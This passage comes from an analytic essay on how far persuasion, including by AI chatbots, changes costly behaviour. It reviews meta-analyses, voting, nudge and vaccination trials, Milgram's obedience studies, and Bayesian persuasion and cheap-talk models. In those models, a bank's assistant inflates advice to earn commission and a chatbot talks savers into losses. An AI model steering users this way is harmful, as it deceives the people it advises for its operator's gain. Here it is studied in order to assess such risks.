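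The change in intentions may not have caused all of the change in behaviour. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments in which the treatment did not change intentions significantly, and behaviour still changed by 0.20. Treatments can affect behaviour in other ways, for example by making people more confident that they can do something. Intentions changed by 0.59 more in the first set of experiments than in these 15, but behaviour changed by only 0.16 more, about a quarter as much. This comparison is crude because the experiments also differed in other ways.

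Later meta-analyses, which Conner and Norman summarise, give a wide range of ratios.

| Experiments pooled | What the treatment changed | Size of that change | Change in behaviour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47, on various behaviours | Intentions | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 11, on physical activity | Intentions | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 25, on physical activity or diet | Intentions | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
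| 87, on various behaviours | Attitudes | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

Some reviews find that persuasive messages have almost as large an effect on behaviour as on opinions. In 2021, Daniel O'Keefe pooled 317 studies of persuasive messages and found effects of similar size on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Keven Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 702 studies of messages that matched the recipient's motives. The effects, expressed as correlations, were 0.21 on attitudes, 0.19 on intentions and 0.18 on observed behaviour.

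The way reviewers chose their studies may explain part of the disagreement. Webb and Sheeran included an experiment in their main analysis only if it had significantly changed intentions. This favours experiments in which chance exaggerated the change in intentions, but not necessarily the change in behaviour, so the true ratio could be higher than 0.55.

Most of this research concerns health, which is a more serious limit for our question. The experimenters encouraged people to exercise, eat better or attend a screening, which most participants probably already thought was good for them. A person has more reasons to change her mind before taking an action that would harm her, so the ratio is probably lower for harmful actions. But a victim of deception doesn't know about those reasons, so the ratio for fraud could be as high as for good advice.

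### Why people do not do what they intended

People often fail to do what they intend, though they rarely do something they don't intend to do. In studies of condom use, cancer screening and exercise, between 26% and 57% of those who intended to act did not.

Many people who don't act on their intentions say they forgot. Others change their minds, which becomes more likely as time passes. In research on condom use, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.60 after a month but only 0.12 after a year. In another study, students reported twice, five weeks apart, whether they intended to study over the winter vacation. The correlation between their intentions and how much they studied was 0.58 among those whose intentions were stable and 0.08 among the rest.

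Habit can also keep a new intention from changing behaviour. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, argue that habit controls actions people have practised often in a stable setting, while intention controls actions that are new or difficult. This helps explain why a new intention affects daily diet less than attendance at a screening. But habit gives the saver little protection from a single bad pension transfer, because she has no routine to override her new intention.

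People sometimes lack the opportunity to do what they intend. A would-be blood donor may be ineligible, and other people may have too little money or free time. Several studies have found that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances. Wallace and colleagues' results suggest that effort and social pressure can also stop people. A saver may give up when the pension company asks for a form she can't find, or when her brother calls the plan foolish.

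One way to close the gap is to get people to decide in advance when, where and how they will act. Psychologists call such a plan an implementation intention, and it usually takes the form "if X happens, then I will do Y". For example, a person who intends to exercise more might decide that if it is Tuesday and she has finished work, she will go straight to the pool. Peter Gollwitzer, who developed the idea, thinks the plan makes people notice the chosen moment and start acting with little further thought.

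In 2006 Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests and found that if-then plans improved goal achievement by 0.65 standard deviations. The latest meta-analysis, *The When and How of Planning* by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024), covers 642 tests and finds average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. The plans worked better when people were highly motivated to reach the goal and when they rehearsed the plan.

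It is less clear why the plans work. They may help people remember to act, or people may feel committed after stating a plan. When Ajzen and two colleagues asked participants to return a short survey about television news, an explicit commitment worked as well as a plan, and adding a plan to the commitment made no difference.

Reminders, plans and help with forms can turn an existing intention into action without changing anyone's opinion. An AI assistant could ask the saver which evening she is free, remind her that evening and fill in the transfer form. Whether this helped or harmed her would depend on whether the transfer was a good idea.

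### How opinion compares with other ways of changing behaviour

In *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) used meta-analyses from health, the environment and other fields to compare many ways of changing behaviour. They grouped the interventions by what each tried to change. The table gives average odds ratios for some of the groups. The last column converts each ratio into the percentage of people who would take an action that 20% would take without the intervention.

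| What the intervention targets | Odds ratio | Share who act, if 20% would anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.11 | 22% |
| General attitudes | 1.35 | 25% |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | 26% |
| Attitudes to the behaviour itself | 2.09 | 34% |
| Material incentives | 2.47 | 38% |
| Social support | 2.53 | 39% |
| Habits | 2.65 | 40% |
| Access | 4.89 | 55% |

Access means making an action possible or easier, for example by providing transport to a vaccination site. Social support means giving people practical help, advice or company as they pursue a particular goal. Albarracín and colleagues conclude that policymakers should help people get past obstacles instead of concentrating on people's knowledge and beliefs. They think the US campaign for COVID-19 vaccination relied too much on building confidence in the vaccines.

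Their results agree with Ajzen and Fishbein's point about specific attitudes, since changing someone's attitude to an action affected behaviour more than changing their general attitudes did. But interventions that target attitudes to an action usually also target norms and perceived control, so we can't attribute the whole effect to attitudes.

The ranking has limits. Albarracín and colleagues compared different studies of different behaviours, and an intervention that aims to change beliefs may also change something else. They also call any odds ratio below 1.44 negligible, but that includes a rise from 20% to 26% in the share of people who act, which could decide an election. The comparison still gives good reason to expect that a chatbot that can also carry out a transaction will change behaviour more than one that can only recommend it.

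### Stated opinions can also be cheap

So far we have treated survey answers as true reports of what people think or plan. But people answer differently when something depends on what they say, and a survey answer has no consequences for the person giving it.

Economists have studied this by measuring hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay for something and what they pay when the money is real. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their real valuations by a factor of about three on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of stated to real value of only 1.35 across 28 studies, though a few very large ratios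 pulled the average well above that. The typical exaggeration therefore seems modest, but it is very large in some settings.

People can favour an action and still refuse to take it when the request is real. Ajzen and two colleagues asked people to contribute to a scholarship fund, first hypothetically and then with real money. Those who agreed only when the question was hypothetical had attitudes to contributing that were just as favourable as those of the people who gave, so a more careful attitude survey would not have identified them.

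Random assignment removes only part of this problem. Suppose a control group says it would give £30 on average and actually gives £10, while a group that talked to a chatbot says £36 and gives £12. The stated increase is £6 and the real one is £2, although both are 20%. The chatbot may instead have only made people want to sound generous, in which case the second group would still say £36 but give £10.

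Even on questions of fact, people may give survey answers they don't fully believe. In surveys, supporters of the US president's party tend to describe the economy as healthier than its opponents do. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered some participants small payments for correct answers to such questions. The payments cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half, and the gap shrank by about 80% when participants could also earn money by admitting that they didn't know. In *You Cannot Be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found that payments and an on-screen request to be accurate each significantly narrowed the partisan gap in answers about the economy.

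Many participants had evidently been answering factual questions to support their side. Paying for accuracy is an imperfect test of sincerity, since some people may give the answer they expect researchers to mark correct even if they don't believe it. It also works only for questions with a correct answer, so researchers can't use it to check whether someone really favours a higher minimum wage. But if a dollar or so can change an answer, a shift in survey answers after a talk with a chatbot may be partly a change in what people are willing to say. A participant who has just heard ten minutes of arguments may move the slider a little to be agreeable.

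### Acting without changing one's mind

Behaviour can also change when opinion does not, for example after someone makes a commitment. A person who has said she will do something is more likely to do it, even if she thinks no better of it than before. In pooled studies of public commitments to save energy or other resources, such behaviour increased by 0.26 to 0.58 standard deviations. This is why the in-principle commitment at step 3 of the earlier table matters. A saver who has agreed to see an adviser may find it awkward to cancel, and if she goes, the adviser can ask for more.

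A second route is to set the default, which is what happens if a person does nothing. Making donation the default on organ-donation forms increased donation by 0.68 standard deviations in research that Albarracín and colleagues cite. People can accept a default without forming any opinion about it. An assistant uses the same route when it selects a fund and asks the saver only to confirm it.

A third is social pressure, which turnout campaigns also use. People change their behaviour when they learn what others do or approve of. College students who overestimate how much their classmates drink tend to drink less when they learn the true figure. LaPiere's hotel owners may be another example, if they disliked having Chinese guests but didn't want an argument at the front desk.

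People often adjust their attitudes to justify what they have already done, so a change in opinion may follow a change in behaviour. A researcher who measures both only at the end may wrongly conclude that the new opinion caused the action.

### Predicting action from a change of opinion

We can use Hackenburg and colleagues' petition study to test how well a change of opinion predicts action. Support in that study rose by 0.15 standard deviations. In the table of pooled experiments, the ratio of behaviour change to opinion change runs from 0.33 to 0.81, so we might expect behaviour to change by 0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations. If we assume a bell curve, as before, the share who sign would rise by at most 5 percentage points, whatever share would have signed anyway, but it actually rose by 19.7 points.

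The prediction was far too low, which suggests that most of the extra signatures the AI got didn't come from changes in measured support. Perhaps many participants already agreed with the petition and just needed someone to ask them and give them a link. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no clear correlation between how much AI changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour.

For a more demanding action, the same calculation could give far too high an estimate. Signing a petition requires no money and little effort, and leaves little time to forget. Moving a pension takes days, involves forms and gives relatives a chance to object. A change of opinion is useful evidence about a later action when the survey asked about that same action, the person can take it soon and easily, and she doesn't hear the other side first. Schuman and Johnson concluded in *Attitudes and behavior* (1976)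 that the link is strong enough to suggest that attitudes affect behaviour, but too weak for researchers to measure attitudes in place of behaviour.

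## How far have human campaigns changed costly behaviour?

Some canvassers, health services and charities have let researchers check against official records whether their campaigns changed what people did. These trials give us a baseline for AI. A chatbot that raised turnout by two percentage points would match a good team of canvassers, but human campaigners almost never shift the vote by two points in the last weeks of a US presidential campaign.

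### Changing votes

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier field experiments on US campaigns and added nine studies of their own. In the earlier experiments, contacting people by post, phone, doorstep visits or advertising within two months of a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. On the most optimistic reading of the data, it changed one vote in 175.

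Because the ballot is secret, most of these researchers had to ask people how they had voted or planned to vote. Others randomly assigned whole precincts and compared the vote counts. The average effect in the precinct studies was −0.02 points.

To test whether the earlier campaigns had just been bad at persuasion, Kalla and Broockman ran new studies with Working America, an experienced canvassing organisation. Voters first joined an online survey panel that asked about many subjects, so they were less likely to connect the surveys with the canvassing. Canvassers then talked to some of them about the candidates and gave the others an unrelated message. In the experiments that measured vote choice within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was again almost exactly zero. Rival campaigns had not cancelled out an effect, because their messages would have reached both groups equally.

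The same canvassers did persuade people in other circumstances. They raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. In August 2016 they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about 6 points, but this gain had disappeared when researchers surveyed the same voters again near election day.

Kalla and Broockman think party labels and competing information explain this pattern. By the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard most of the arguments they care about, and most agree with their party on the issues. Voters in ballot measures and primaries have no party label to guide them. Campaign contact moved votes by about 3 points in ballot measures and perhaps 4 or 5 in primaries, though the estimate for primaries is much less certain.

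Working America's canvassing is an important exception. The group ran early experiments to find out which kinds of voter its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on them. According to Kalla and Broockman's summary for campaigners, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than choosing voters by polling and intuition. The evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide, and they warn that the result may be a fluke. But a chatbot that held thousands of conversations a day could run such tests far more cheaply than canvassers can.

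### Getting people to vote

Turnout is easier to study because US states record who voted, but not whom they voted for. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) randomly assigned 180,002 Michigan households to a control group or to one of four letters. Each letter went to about 20,000 households 11 days before the August 2006 primary. All four urged people to do their civic duty and vote, and three added social pressure.

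| Letter | Turnout | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 29.7% | |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Adds that researchers will study whether the recipient votes | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
| Lists the household's own voting record and promises an update | 34.5% | 4.9 points |
| Lists the neighbours' records too, and promises everyone an update | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

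Of the people who would otherwise have stayed at home, about one in nine voted because of the last letter (8.1 / 70.3). At 30 cents a letter, each extra vote cost $1.93, against roughly $20 for door-to-door canvassing. Many recipients were annoyed enough to phone and demand to be taken off the mailing list. The effect was still visible that November but later weakened. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, suggests that the effect may have faded with time or that interest in the next presidential contest may have overshadowed it.

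Gerber and his co-authors interpret the results with a standard model of why people vote. In a slightly simplified form, a person votes if

$$pB + \beta_1 D_I + \alpha \pi > C$$

$p$ is the chance that her vote decides the election, and $B$ is how much better her preferred candidate would be for her. $D_I$ is her satisfaction at doing her duty, $\pi$ is the chance that other people find out whether she voted, and $C$ is the time and effort voting takes. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\alpha$ reflect how much duty and other people's opinions matter to her. Since $p$ is tiny, her decision depends mainly on whether duty and reputation outweigh the time and effort. The civic duty letter appealed to $D_I$, and the last two letters increased $\pi$.

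The model helps explain why turnout is easier to change than vote choice. Most people already think they should vote, so a campaign to mobilise them only has to sway those for whom the benefits and costs of voting are nearly equal. To change someone's vote, a campaign has to get her to abandon a candidate she prefers. Social pressure also has less effect on vote choice, because nobody can send her neighbours a list of whom she voted for. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers raised turnout by nearly 2 points, but their persuasion experiment in the same campaign had no detectable effect on support for their presidential or Senate candidate.

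Time and effort are a poor guide to how hard it is to get people to do something. Turning out to vote may take an hour, while voting for the other party takes no longer than voting for one's own. Yet human campaigners have had more success in getting people to turn out than in getting them to switch parties, because people were already inclined to vote.

Little of the Michigan letters' effect came from the appeal itself. Only the civic duty letter was purely persuasion under DellaVigna and Gentzkow's definition, and it raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. A promise to tell the neighbours, which changes the real consequences of staying at home, added more than 6 points.

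### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives. Typical examples are reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with what other people do. More than 200 government teams around the world, often called nudge units, now use them.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) drew on the complete records of two large American nudge units. It compared 126 of their randomised trials, with over 23 million participants, with 26 trials from academic journals. The journal trials raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The nudge units' trials raised it by an average of 1.4 points, from 17.3% in the control groups.

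Most of the difference comes from which results get published. The typical treatment group had 484 people in the journal trials and about 10,000 in the nudge units' trials. With 484 people, an estimate normally has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Suppose 100 academic teams each test a nudge that really adds 1.4 points. By luck, about nine will get a significant positive result, averaging about 5.5 points. If only those nine publish, readers will think the nudge is almost four times as effective as it is.

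DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers and journals were ten times less likely to write up and publish a trial without a significant result. They calculate that the journal average would have been 3.9 points without this selection, so selection accounts for 60–70% of the gap. Most of the rest reflects differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often used face-to-face contact or redesigned the choice itself. Academics also overestimated the effect of the nudge units' trials. The median researcher predicted 4 points, while the median practitioner predicted 1.95.

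Selective publication also led to a dispute over a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, which pooled 447 effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for selective publication and found an average of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and found −0.01.

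On the blog Data Colada, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, doubt corrections that imply defaults do nothing, but they also think the averages were never meaningful. They looked up the largest effect on food choices in the meta-analysis and found that it came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when served bigger portions. They see no point in averaging that with the effect of rearranging a menu.

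Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both corrections assume true effects follow a bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91% of the observed effects are positive. In the models, this mismatch arises because researchers hid the failures. But it may instead arise because most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

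Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates of the effect of trying to change environmental behaviour without incentives. They found strong evidence that the average effect was zero, but when they left out one family of correction methods, the data no longer favoured either an effect or no effect.

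DellaVigna and Linos's figure is more useful than any of these averages. They had every trial that the two units ran, so they did not have to guess what was missing. Their sample also leaves out defaults and cash, so 1.4 points is a fair estimate of the effect of an official letter or email that asks for something small and usually good for the recipient. A letter that asked for something harmful would probably have less effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on emotion and decision-making, notes that nudges work better when they point people towards an option they already wanted.

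### Messages, cash and free rides

Vaccination is a useful test because health records show who got vaccinated. In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021) recruited 8,286 Swedish adults under 50 as their age groups became eligible for a first COVID-19 vaccine. They offered one group 200 kronor (about $24) to get vaccinated within 30 days. Three other groups did short exercises meant to persuade them. The first listed people who would benefit from their vaccination, the second wrote arguments that might convince someone else, and the third took a quiz about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness.

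| | Change in intention to get vaccinated | Change in actual vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 3.7 points | 4.2 points |
| The three exercises combined | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |

In the control group, 71.6% got vaccinated within the month. With cash, about 15% of the people who would otherwise not have come in that time did. The gain was still there 50 days after the survey, so the money did more than speed up vaccinations that were about to happen anyway. The 1.2-point gain from the exercises could easily be due to chance. If we take both figures for the exercises at face value, behaviour changed about two-thirds as much as intentions, which is within the range in the earlier table of pooled experiments.

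*Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, a follow-up study in Sweden, found that paying people to get vaccinated did not reduce later vaccinations or trust. This is evidence against the worry that people who have been paid to act will later refuse to do so without payment.

Messages did better in a much larger American trial, though the gain was still small. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with more than 3.66 million patients of the pharmacy chain CVS who had already had their first COVID-19 vaccinations. In November 2022, most of them received two sets of text messages about a new booster, while a control group received none. The reminders raised uptake within 30 days by 1.05 percentage points, from about 5%. After 90 days, the gain was still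 between 0.8 and 1.05 points, depending on the message. The Swedish trial was far too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

Some patients were also offered a free return taxi ride to the pharmacy. Both behavioural scientists and members of the public expected this to work better than the other messages, but it added nothing to the effect of a plain reminder. These patients had managed to get vaccinated before, so transport was probably not what was stopping them. The result therefore may not conflict with Albarracín and colleagues' ranking, which put access first.

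Cash does not always work either. Milkman and her co-authors note that payments for COVID-19 vaccination had no measurable effect in several American studies. The Swedish researchers made their offer when vaccines had just become available, and suggest that people who remain unvaccinated later may be more reluctant. A small payment may persuade people who haven't got round to being vaccinated, but not those who think the vaccine is dangerous.

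### Milgram's obedience experiments

In all these trials, people could ignore a letter or a text without penalty, and the requested action was usually good for them or others. The best-known evidence that ordinary people will do something they believe is harmful comes from experiments that Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran in 1961 and 1962. He described the first results in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) and the full series in his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974).

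In the first version of an obedience experiment, 40 men thought they were taking part in a study of learning and memory. The experimenter told each man to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts, although the learner had pounded on the wall and then stopped answering. Many sweated, trembled or begged to stop. They had already been paid about $4 and knew they could keep it whatever happened, so they had no financial reason to continue.

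Milgram then changed one feature of the situation at a time.

| Condition | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Participant must hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | About 20% |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to continue | 10% |
| Participant chooses the voltage himself | 2.5% |
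| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 0% |

Almost nobody gave severe shocks when participants could choose the shock level, so a hidden wish to hurt someone does not explain their behaviour. The experimenter's words do not explain it either, since most people disobeyed when the experimenter said much the same things by telephone. A chatbot is more like the experimenter on the telephone than the one in the room, which is some reason to expect people to obey it less.

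The experimenter offered very little argument. He assured participants that the shocks would do no permanent damage, but he did not try to convince them that hurting the learner was right. This differs from persuading people with reasons. A person can carry on while still believing she ought to stop, which is close to what Noggle calls an akratic choice.

The small steps may also have mattered. Each switch seemed only slightly different from the last, so someone who had just given 150 volts would struggle to explain why 165 was unacceptable. But Milgram used the same steps in every condition, so his experiments can't show how much they contributed. When participants chose the voltage themselves, the small steps were not enough to make them keep raising it.

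Better evidence on sequences of requests comes from Freedman and Fraser's *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They asked Californian housewives to let a team of men spend two hours in their homes listing household products. Only 22% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few survey questions three days earlier. No team ever came, so the women had only agreed in principle. Later studies have usually found smaller effects.

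Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's recordings for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2013), found that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people many more times than the four phrases allowed. Some participants also doubted that the shocks were real. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, 56% said they had fully believed they were, and another 24% thought they probably were. Perry and three colleagues later reanalysed his unpublished data and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Obedience among people who thought they were hurting someone was therefore probably below 65%.

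Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher dispute whether the participants were obeying at all. They argue that people continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific purpose. A later replication gives this some support. Jerry Burger and two colleagues found that none of its participants continued after hearing the fourth phrase, the only one that is plainly an order.

Ethical rules now forbid a full repeat of Milgram's experiment, so Burger's replication, reported in *Replicating Milgram* (2009), was only partial. He stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In the version he copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants had gone past that point, and 26 of those 33 had continued to the end, at 450 volts. In Burger's study, 28 of 40 were ready to continue past 150 volts, even though he had screened out people who might find it too stressful and had told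 everyone three times that they could leave and keep their money. Obedience up to that point had apparently not fallen much in 45 years, but we don't know how many would have reached 450 volts.

Milgram's participants thought they were harming someone else, and the harm to themselves was distress and acting against their own values. We therefore can't infer from his results how many people would hand over their savings under the same conditions. The results do show that behaviour can change greatly without any change of opinion, at least for an hour in a laboratory with a trusted authority nearby.

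### The human baselines

The effects below are not strictly comparable, because the control groups differ and some actions were much rarer than others to begin with. Vaccination cannot be undone, so a lasting effect there means that the control group did not catch up. The figure for Milgram compares men under orders with men who chose the voltage themselves, two conditions he ran at different times.

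| Behaviour | Cost to the person | Method | Effect (percentage points) | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for a different candidate in a US general election | No extra time, but giving up a preferred candidate | Campaign contact in the last two months | 0.1 | Earlier contact has larger effects, which fade by election day |
| Turning out in a primary | Perhaps an hour | Letter about civic duty | 1.8 | Not known for this letter alone |
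| Turning out in a primary | Perhaps an hour, plus embarrassment for staying at home | Letter that promises to tell the neighbours | 8.1 | Partly, then it weakened |
| Responding to a government letter or email | Usually a little time | Nudges by two US nudge units | 1.4 | The average covers only the action each trial recorded |
| First COVID-19 vaccination, Sweden | A trip and possible side effects | Persuasive exercises | 1.2, possibly chance | No clear effect to last |
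| First COVID-19 vaccination, Sweden | The same, less $24 | Cash | 4.2 | Yes, for at least 50 days |
| COVID-19 booster, US | A trip and possible side effects | Text reminders | 1.05 | Mostly, at 90 days |
| COVID-19 booster, US | The same, without the fare | Free ride added to a reminder | None beyond the reminder | No added effect to last |
| Giving what seem to be dangerous shocks | Distress and acting against one's own values | Orders from an experimenter in the room | About 60 | Milgram studied a single session |

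## Can a person who responds to incentives be talked into a loss?

Economists often model people as weighing what they would gain from an action against what they would lose. Such a person refuses anything that looks like a bad deal. How easily a speaker can still talk her into a loss depends largely on what she knows about him and how she reacts to what he tells her.

### How many people act after a change of mind

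Let $v$ be how worthwhile an action seems to a person, who acts if $v$ exceeds a threshold $c$. The threshold is higher for actions that take more money, time or trouble. Suppose $v$ follows a bell curve across the population, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The share of people who act is then $1 - \Phi(c)$, where $\Phi(c)$ is the share of the bell curve below $c$. If a message raises everyone's $v$ by $d$, the share who act becomes $1 - \Phi(c - d)$. The table uses $d = 0.15$.

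| Threshold $c$ | Share who act without the message | Share who act with it | Extra people per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 56% | 60 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 19.8% | 39 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 0.8 |

The message shifts everyone's opinion by the same amount, but only people who were already within 0.15 of the threshold for acting change their behaviour. When an action is rare or requires a sacrifice, few people are that close, so the same shift in opinion leads fewer people to act.

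The proportional effect, however, grows as $c$ rises. At $c = 3$ the message raises the number of people who act by about 60%, so an operator who sent it to a million people would get roughly 840 more of them to act. That figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve's tail, which nobody knows for most actions that involve a loss.

Voting experiments support the idea of a threshold. Arceneaux and Nickerson (2009), in *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?*, reanalysed 11 randomised trials of door-to-door canvassing. The results fitted a model in which canvassers mobilise only people who are nearly indifferent between voting and staying at home. People who seldom vote are nearly indifferent only in prominent elections, and canvassing raised their turnout more in those elections than in quiet ones.

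Methods other than persuasion can also get people over the threshold. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three ways to change behaviour, which are altering incentives, making an action easier, and providing information. In this model, information raises $v$ and making the action easier lowers $c$. The AI in the petition study may have done both, which would help explain why it got far more signatures than we would expect from the change in measured support.

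The threshold model gives the number of people who act, but not the number who lose by acting. A person loses when she takes an action that seems worthwhile but isn't, so we need to know whether talk can lead someone who reasons well to make that mistake.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a listener who knows that the speaker chose his evidence to suit himself. She is "Bayesian", meaning that she changes her beliefs exactly as far as the evidence warrants.

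In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, while the judge wants the right verdict. Each defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must report the result honestly.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

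| | Incriminating result | Clearing result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 people with an incriminating result are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

Her verdict is right for the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, or 70% of the time. She would have been right just as often if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has changed most of her decisions without making her better or worse off on average, although a perfect investigation would have let her get every case right.

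A rational listener who understands how the speaker chose his evidence won't lose on average by hearing it, because she can always ignore it. She may still lose in a particular case.

We can also work out how often a speaker can move such a listener. Let $p$ be the chance that acting is right for her, and let $t$ be how sure she must be before she acts. If she judges the evidence correctly, acting must be right in at least a fraction $t$ of the cases in which she acts. Since it is right in only a fraction $p$ of all cases, she can act in at most

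$$\frac{p}{t}$$

of them. For the judge, this is $0.3 / 0.5 = 60\%$.

The threshold $t$ depends on what she stands to gain or lose. If she gains $G$ when acting is right and loses $L$ when it is wrong, she should act only if she thinks the probability that it is right is at least $t = L / (G + L)$. Suppose the risky fund has a 30% chance of suiting our saver, and switching would gain her £1,000 if it does and lose her £9,000 if it doesn't. She should then be at least 90% sure before she switches, and even the most skilful honest salesman could persuade at most a third of savers like her. Incentives therefore protect a rational person, because the more she could lose, the stronger the evidence she requires.

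Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the speaker couldn't gain more from a rational listener by using any other kind of communication. If we had $p$ and $t$ right and a chatbot got half of these savers to switch, at least some of them must have misjudged what it told them.

### When words cost nothing

The prosecutor in this example can't hide or falsify a result, which is realistic where the law or a public record keeps the speaker honest. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Drug companies, similarly, must submit a trial's design to the regulator before they run it.

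A chatbot's claims often come with no such guarantee. In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tadepalli (2022) asked whether the model could help people learn from a persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that he thought getting an AI to tell the truth was a much bigger challenge, which the model leaves out.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that a speaker can make without penalty and the listener can't check. The standard account is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). If the prosecutor could just assert that a defendant was guilty, he would do so every time, and the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. He can influence her only because he has to report his results honestly.

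Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker's and listener's interests partly agree. Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version of the model in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, and we can apply it to the saver. Let $\theta$ be the share of her savings that she ought to put into the risky fund, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bank's assistant knows $\theta$, but it wants her to invest $\theta + b$ because the bank earns commission. Each side is worse off the further her choice is from the share that side prefers.

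Suppose $b = 0.1$. If the saver believed any exact figure, the assistant would add 10 percentage points to the true one. If she subtracted 10, it would add 20, and so on, so she can't rely on exact figures. But she can rely on a rougher message that $\theta$ is either "low" or "high", divided at some cut-off $x$. She then invests the middle of the range she hears, which is $x/2$ or $(1 + x)/2$. The assistant has no reason to lie if, when $\theta$ is exactly $x$, the share it wants is halfway between those two choices:

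$$x + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1 + x}{2}\right), \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

The assistant's advice influences her less as their interests diverge. With $b = 0.1$, the cut-off is 0.3, and she invests 15% after "low" and 65% after "high". With $b = 0.02$, the assistant can credibly distinguish five ranges. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, there is no cut-off, and she does whatever she would have done without advice.

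Two parties' interests can conflict on one question and agree on another. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants the customer to buy either one. The customer should ignore claims that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better for the customer. In Wolitzky's example, honest advice about which product is better raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds and also benefits the customer.

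A thief's interests are directly opposed to his victim's. If she knew he was a thief and reasoned well, his assertions alone could not get her to hand over money.

### How a listener can still lose

These results depend on assumptions that often fail outside the models. Each invented case below shows one way persuasion can lead to a loss when these assumptions fail.

1. The speaker's aim is hidden. Maya asks a free budgeting app which loan to take. She doesn't know that one lender pays the app for every customer it sends, so she treats the recommendation as neutral and pays £600 more in interest than she needed to.
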